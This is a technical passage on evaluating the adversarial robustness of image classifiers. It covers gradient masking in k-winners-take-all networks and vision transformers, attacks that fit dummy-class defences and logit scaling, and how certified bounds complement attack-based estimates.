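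In the larger comparison, AutoAttack did significantly better than PGD even where PGD with a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ clearly beat APGD, because FAB is less affected by this kind of distortion. So if a margin attack improves when its step grows to $2\varepsilon$, the tester should add restarts until the accuracy stops falling, and also run FAB.

### A classifier whose output jumps

A $k$-winners-take-all layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values the layer keeps, and this makes the logits jump. The gradient is accurate between two jumps, but that region is very small, and the gradient doesn't indicate how the logits behave beyond it.

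Xiao and co-authors built a CIFAR-10 network with such layers and reported 52.4% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Croce and Hein's results for it are in per cent:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28 |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five runs | 31.27 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50 |
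| Square Attack, ten runs of up to 10,000 queries, on 500 pictures | 8.0 |

FAB failed on every image, presumably because it treats the decision boundary as flat. The 8-point gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR is only slightly wider than the gaps on some well-behaved networks. A tester who ran only those two attacks might have settled on 32%, four times the lowest figure in the table.

AutoAttack's figure was more than twice as high as the last one. With 500 pictures, an estimate of 8.0% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. A single run at the default budget isn't enough on a network like this, so the tester should keep raising the number of queries and restarts in the gradient-free attack until the result stops changing.

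### Saturation inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information from them through attention. In each attention layer, the network computes a score for every pair of patches, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to average the patches' values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

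The scores come from $Q$ and $K$, the values are in $V$, $d$ is the number of entries per patch in $Q$ and $K$, and an ordinary network has $\lambda = 1$. Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argued in 2024 that these softmaxes can underflow just as the final one does. If $a_i$ is the weight that belongs to score $s_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,(\delta_{ij} - a_j),$$

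where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. When the top score leads by more than 103.3, single precision stores one weight as 1 and the rest as 0, so every one of these derivatives is zero. The zeros occur before the logits, and no choice of final loss can undo them.

In a normally trained transformer with 12 blocks, the top attention score's lead reached roughly 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the last. Such large leads needn't stop an attack completely, because the gradient can still pass through $V$ and the skip connections around the attention layer. Counting zero gradients at the input image can therefore miss the problem.

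Jain and Dutta's remedy is to make $\lambda$ smaller during the attack. They either use the same factor in every block or choose one for each block by gradient ascent. The table gives accuracies in per cent for adversarially trained transformers after 100 attack steps at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data | Loss | $\lambda = 1$ | One factor | Factor per block |
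|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 61.10 | 59.43 | 58.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 59.98 | 58.13 | 57.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | DLR | 60.03 | 58.31 | 57.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 30.01 | 27.76 | 27.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 29.03 | 27.08 | 26.31 |
| ImageNet-100 | cross-entropy | 29.75 | 27.03 | 26.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 28.69 | 26.48 | 25.81 |

Switching from cross-entropy to Carlini-Wagner lowers accuracy by about a point, and rescaling the attention scores lowers it by another two or three.

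These robust accuracies appear to be those of the rescaled network, which could simply be less robust than the original. Dividing the final logits by a constant never changes the predicted class, but rescaling attention scores produces a different classifier. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy moved from 87.43% to 87.01% with one factor and to 87.31% with a factor per block. The gradient ascent also adjusts the factors to maximize the change in the network's internal features. A tester who uses this method should run the final adversarial images through the unmodified network and count only those it misclassifies.

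Part of the effect is probably still real. On another adversarially trained transformer, accuracy was 59.12% under PGD, 54.24% with rescaled attention and 53.14% under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack ran on the original network, PGD's figure was about six points too high, but AutoAttack found the missed adversarial examples without changing the attention scores. Accuracy stayed above zero after 20 steps of PGD even at $\varepsilon = 100/255$, which is a stronger sign of masking.

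The natural check is to plot, for each block, a histogram of the gap between the two largest attention scores. If many gaps are above 16.6, where the derivative for the top score rounds to zero, the attack is worth repeating with smaller scores.

### Dummy classes and the wrong margin

A margin attack can fail even when every gradient is accurate, if the margin in its loss isn't the one that decides the classifier's answer. Wang and co-authors (2024) proposed DUCAT, a defence that gives a $K$-class network $2K$ logits, so that each real class $y$ has a dummy partner, $y+K$. Training steers ordinary images towards the real class and attacked images towards its dummy. At test time, the classifier picks the class with the largest of the $2K$ logits and, if that class is a dummy, returns its real partner.

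An ordinary margin attack counts as successful when

$$z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i < 0.$$

On a DUCAT network, that can happen without any change in the answer, because the logit that overtakes $z_y$ may belong to the dummy partner. The answer is wrong only if

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0.$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog, 3 for dummy cat and 0 for dummy dog, and an attack changes them to 3, 1.5, 5 and 0. The ordinary margin falls from 1 to −2, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the margin between the higher of the two cat logits and the higher of the two dog logits, which determines whether the picture is misclassified, rises from 3 to 3.5. The attack has therefore moved the picture further from being classified as a dog.

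In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (March 2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues built an attack for the correct condition. They tested it at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on networks that combine DUCAT with standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) or one of two variants, MART and Consistency-AT. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data, training | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
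|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 88.81 | 62.71 | 73.03 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 57.81 | 58.23 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 63.80 | 74.90 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 70.71 | 29.56 | 48.60 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 34.32 | 29.66 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29 | 30.73 | 49.95 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

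The headline fall from 58.61% to 29.52% is for the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-AT. A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for what seems to be the same network, so the exact figures are a little uncertain, but the drop is about 30 points in both cases.

The Carlini-Wagner loss overestimated robustness by more than plain PGD with cross-entropy did on five of the six networks, and the gap was 19 points in two cases. This is probably because the dummy partner is usually the runner-up. When it is, the Carlini-Wagner loss rewards raising only the dummy's logit, whereas cross-entropy gives the other classes at least some weight.

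DAWA divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, as MIFPE does, and then maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

where $\tilde z$ stands for the rescaled logits, and the code treats both the gap and $\alpha$ as constants when it differentiates. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the attack switches between the real class and its dummy. A value of about 2 worked best on the PGD-AT network, and a nearly hard switch was weaker.

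There is a simpler way to see what this loss does. Let $p$ be the softmax of $\tilde z$. If $c$ equals one divided by the gap, the gradient of DAWA's loss is exactly the gradient of

$$-\log\left(p_y + p_{y+K}\right),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss after merging each real class with its dummy. Someone who meets a different defence of this kind can start from the same idea, by merging all the outputs that lead to the same answer before computing the loss.

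Dividing by the gap between the two largest logits is risky here. When a real class and its dummy are nearly tied, the gap is close to zero, so the rescaled logits become very large and the other classes stop contributing to the gradient. DAWA may therefore still overestimate robustness. The gap between the pair and the highest-scoring class outside it would be a safer divisor.

Scoring must also follow the classifier's decision rule. Counting an image as successfully attacked because a dummy class has the largest logit underestimates robustness.

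### Gradient-free attacks as a cross-check

An attack that uses only the classifier's outputs can succeed where every gradient is useless, as Square Attack did on the $k$-winners-take-all network. A common alternative, SPSA, estimates the gradient from pairs of trial changes. It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1, computes

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\alpha v) - L(x-\alpha v)}{2\alpha}\,v,$$

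and averages the result over several draws.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), SPSA exposed gradient masking. Kernel machines classify a picture by its similarity to the training pictures. Random feature classifiers approximate them faster by multiplying the picture by a matrix of random numbers and passing the result through a fixed function. For one measure of similarity, the Laplacian kernel, the random numbers come from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. Some features then oscillate rapidly as the picture changes, so the slope of the loss at one point is little help in predicting the loss even a short distance away.

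Robust accuracy on these classifiers was substantially lower under SPSA than under PGD or APGD, and Yadav and colleagues warn readers not to take the gradient-based figures at face value. Their gradient-based attacks all used cross-entropy, so they haven't shown directly that a margin loss fails too. A margin loss probably would fail, because the classifier computes its logits from the oscillating features.

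On their other models, SPSA was weaker than PGD. At $\varepsilon = 12/255$, for example, a Laplacian kernel machine kept 69.83% accuracy on pictures of clothing under SPSA and 51.74% under PGD. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation that nothing masks the gradients. That is too strong, because their SPSA attack was weak. It averaged 16 draws for most models, and these pictures have 784 pixels. With $n$ draws and $d$ pixels, the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is typically about

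$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{800}} \approx 0.14.$$

A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is good evidence of gradient masking, but a failure to beat it is informative only if the gradient-free attack was strong enough to have won.

### When the scores are unreliable

Defences can also mislead gradient-free attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random positive factor $m$ for each query. This doesn't change the model's predictions or accuracy, but an attacker can no longer compare scores between queries.

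This is enough to make Square Attack fail, because it keeps a trial change only if the score improves. If $m$ happens to be small on one query, the returned margin is close to zero. Later queries with a large $m$ can't improve on that value unless they already cause an error, so the attack stops making progress.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack succeeded on 100% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but on 43% with $m$ drawn between 0.5 and 1,000. In another run, raising the budget from 1,000 to 5,000 queries left the success rate at 44.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that results like this show genuine robustness, but a stalled attack would also produce them.

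The original network had no robustness at this $\varepsilon$, so the scaled one has none either. A white-box attacker can read the logits before the scaling. Even with the scaling in place, the signs of the Carlini-Wagner gradient don't depend on $m$.

Dashtbani and colleagues defend only against attackers who see the outputs. They tested one such attacker who tries to average out the randomness. Averaging ten queries at each step hardly helped, giving a success rate of 42.5%, but averaging 100 raised the rate to 73%.

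An attacker may be able to get round the defence with far fewer queries. In the paper's threat model, the attacker receives the scaled logits, and the DLR loss is a ratio of logit differences, so $m$ cancels out. A Square Attack that ranks its trial changes by DLR would therefore need no averaging on a model with three or more classes. This wouldn't work as well if the model returned probabilities, because most of them round to 0 or 1 when $m$ is large.

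Attacks that use only the predicted class are another option. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has little effect on these, although such attacks need far more queries.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Neither AutoAttack nor any fixed pair of losses covers all these cases. The general rule is to find the part of the defence that makes the attack fail and to build an attack that avoids or replaces it.

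In *Keep It Real*, for example, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. One defence used a neural compression model called Hyperprior. The table shows this defence's accuracy under ten steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, always with cross-entropy, for different ways of computing the gradient.

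| How the attack handles the compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% |
| Differentiates through it | 78.72% |
| Ignores it completely | 27.16% |
| Uses it, but treats its derivative as 1 | 3.18% |
| Uses it, but differentiates through an imitation | 0.02% |

Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate the compression model's output. At each step, the attack ran the picture through the real defence, then used the imitation's gradient to update the picture. A margin loss alone would probably not have helped, because its gradient would also have had to pass through the compression model.

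Two results in this study suggest checks for other tests. The attack that ignored the defence was far stronger than the one with full access to it, which should never happen if the gradients are sound. Räber and colleagues also replaced the gradient through the compression model with random noise. After 400 steps, accuracy was 78.74% with noise and 79.18% with the real gradient, so the real gradient helped the attack no more than noise did.

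Differentiating through the defence sometimes works better than using the imitation. Against HiFiC, a compression model designed to produce realistic pictures, it left 6.65% accuracy, while the imitation left 7.98%. The number of steps also still matters after the attack has been adapted. Accuracy with CRDR, another model of this kind, was 24.36% after ten steps and 6.46% after 400. The paper's conclusion that realistic compression seems inherently robust therefore looks rather optimistic.

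Defences against gradient-free attacks also need to be tested with attacks adapted to them. One such defence, AAA, changes the logits so that the loss an attacker sees rises and falls like a sine wave. Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images against it. Dashtbani and colleagues made the attack reverse direction after ten steps without progress, and the success rate rose to 81.42%.

### What a certified bound adds

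Even a well-adapted attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certified bound limits the error from the other side. For each picture, a verification method computes a number $b$ such that

$$\min_{i\ne y}\left(z_y(x') - z_i(x')\right) \ge b \quad\text{for every permitted } x'.$$

If $b$ is positive, no permitted change can produce an error. One way to find $b$ is to start with the range of values each pixel may take and work out, layer by layer, the range each number inside the network can reach. This method doesn't search for adversarial examples, so masked gradients can't cause it to overestimate robustness.

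Croce and Hein's evaluation includes an MNIST network by Zhang and co-authors (2020) with a certified bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, at least 93.32% of the test pictures are provably safe, and AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 pictures are undecided. APGD gave 95.32% with cross-entropy and 94.88% with targeted DLR, so the margin attack overestimated robustness by at least 0.9 points. Square Attack accounted for nearly all of that gap.

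The bound is this tight partly because Zhang and co-authors trained the network to be easy to verify. A picture without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since $b$ may be negative only because the calculated ranges are too wide. A certificate also has to use the margin that determines the prediction. On a dummy-class network, that margin is the larger logit of the true pair minus the largest logit outside the pair.
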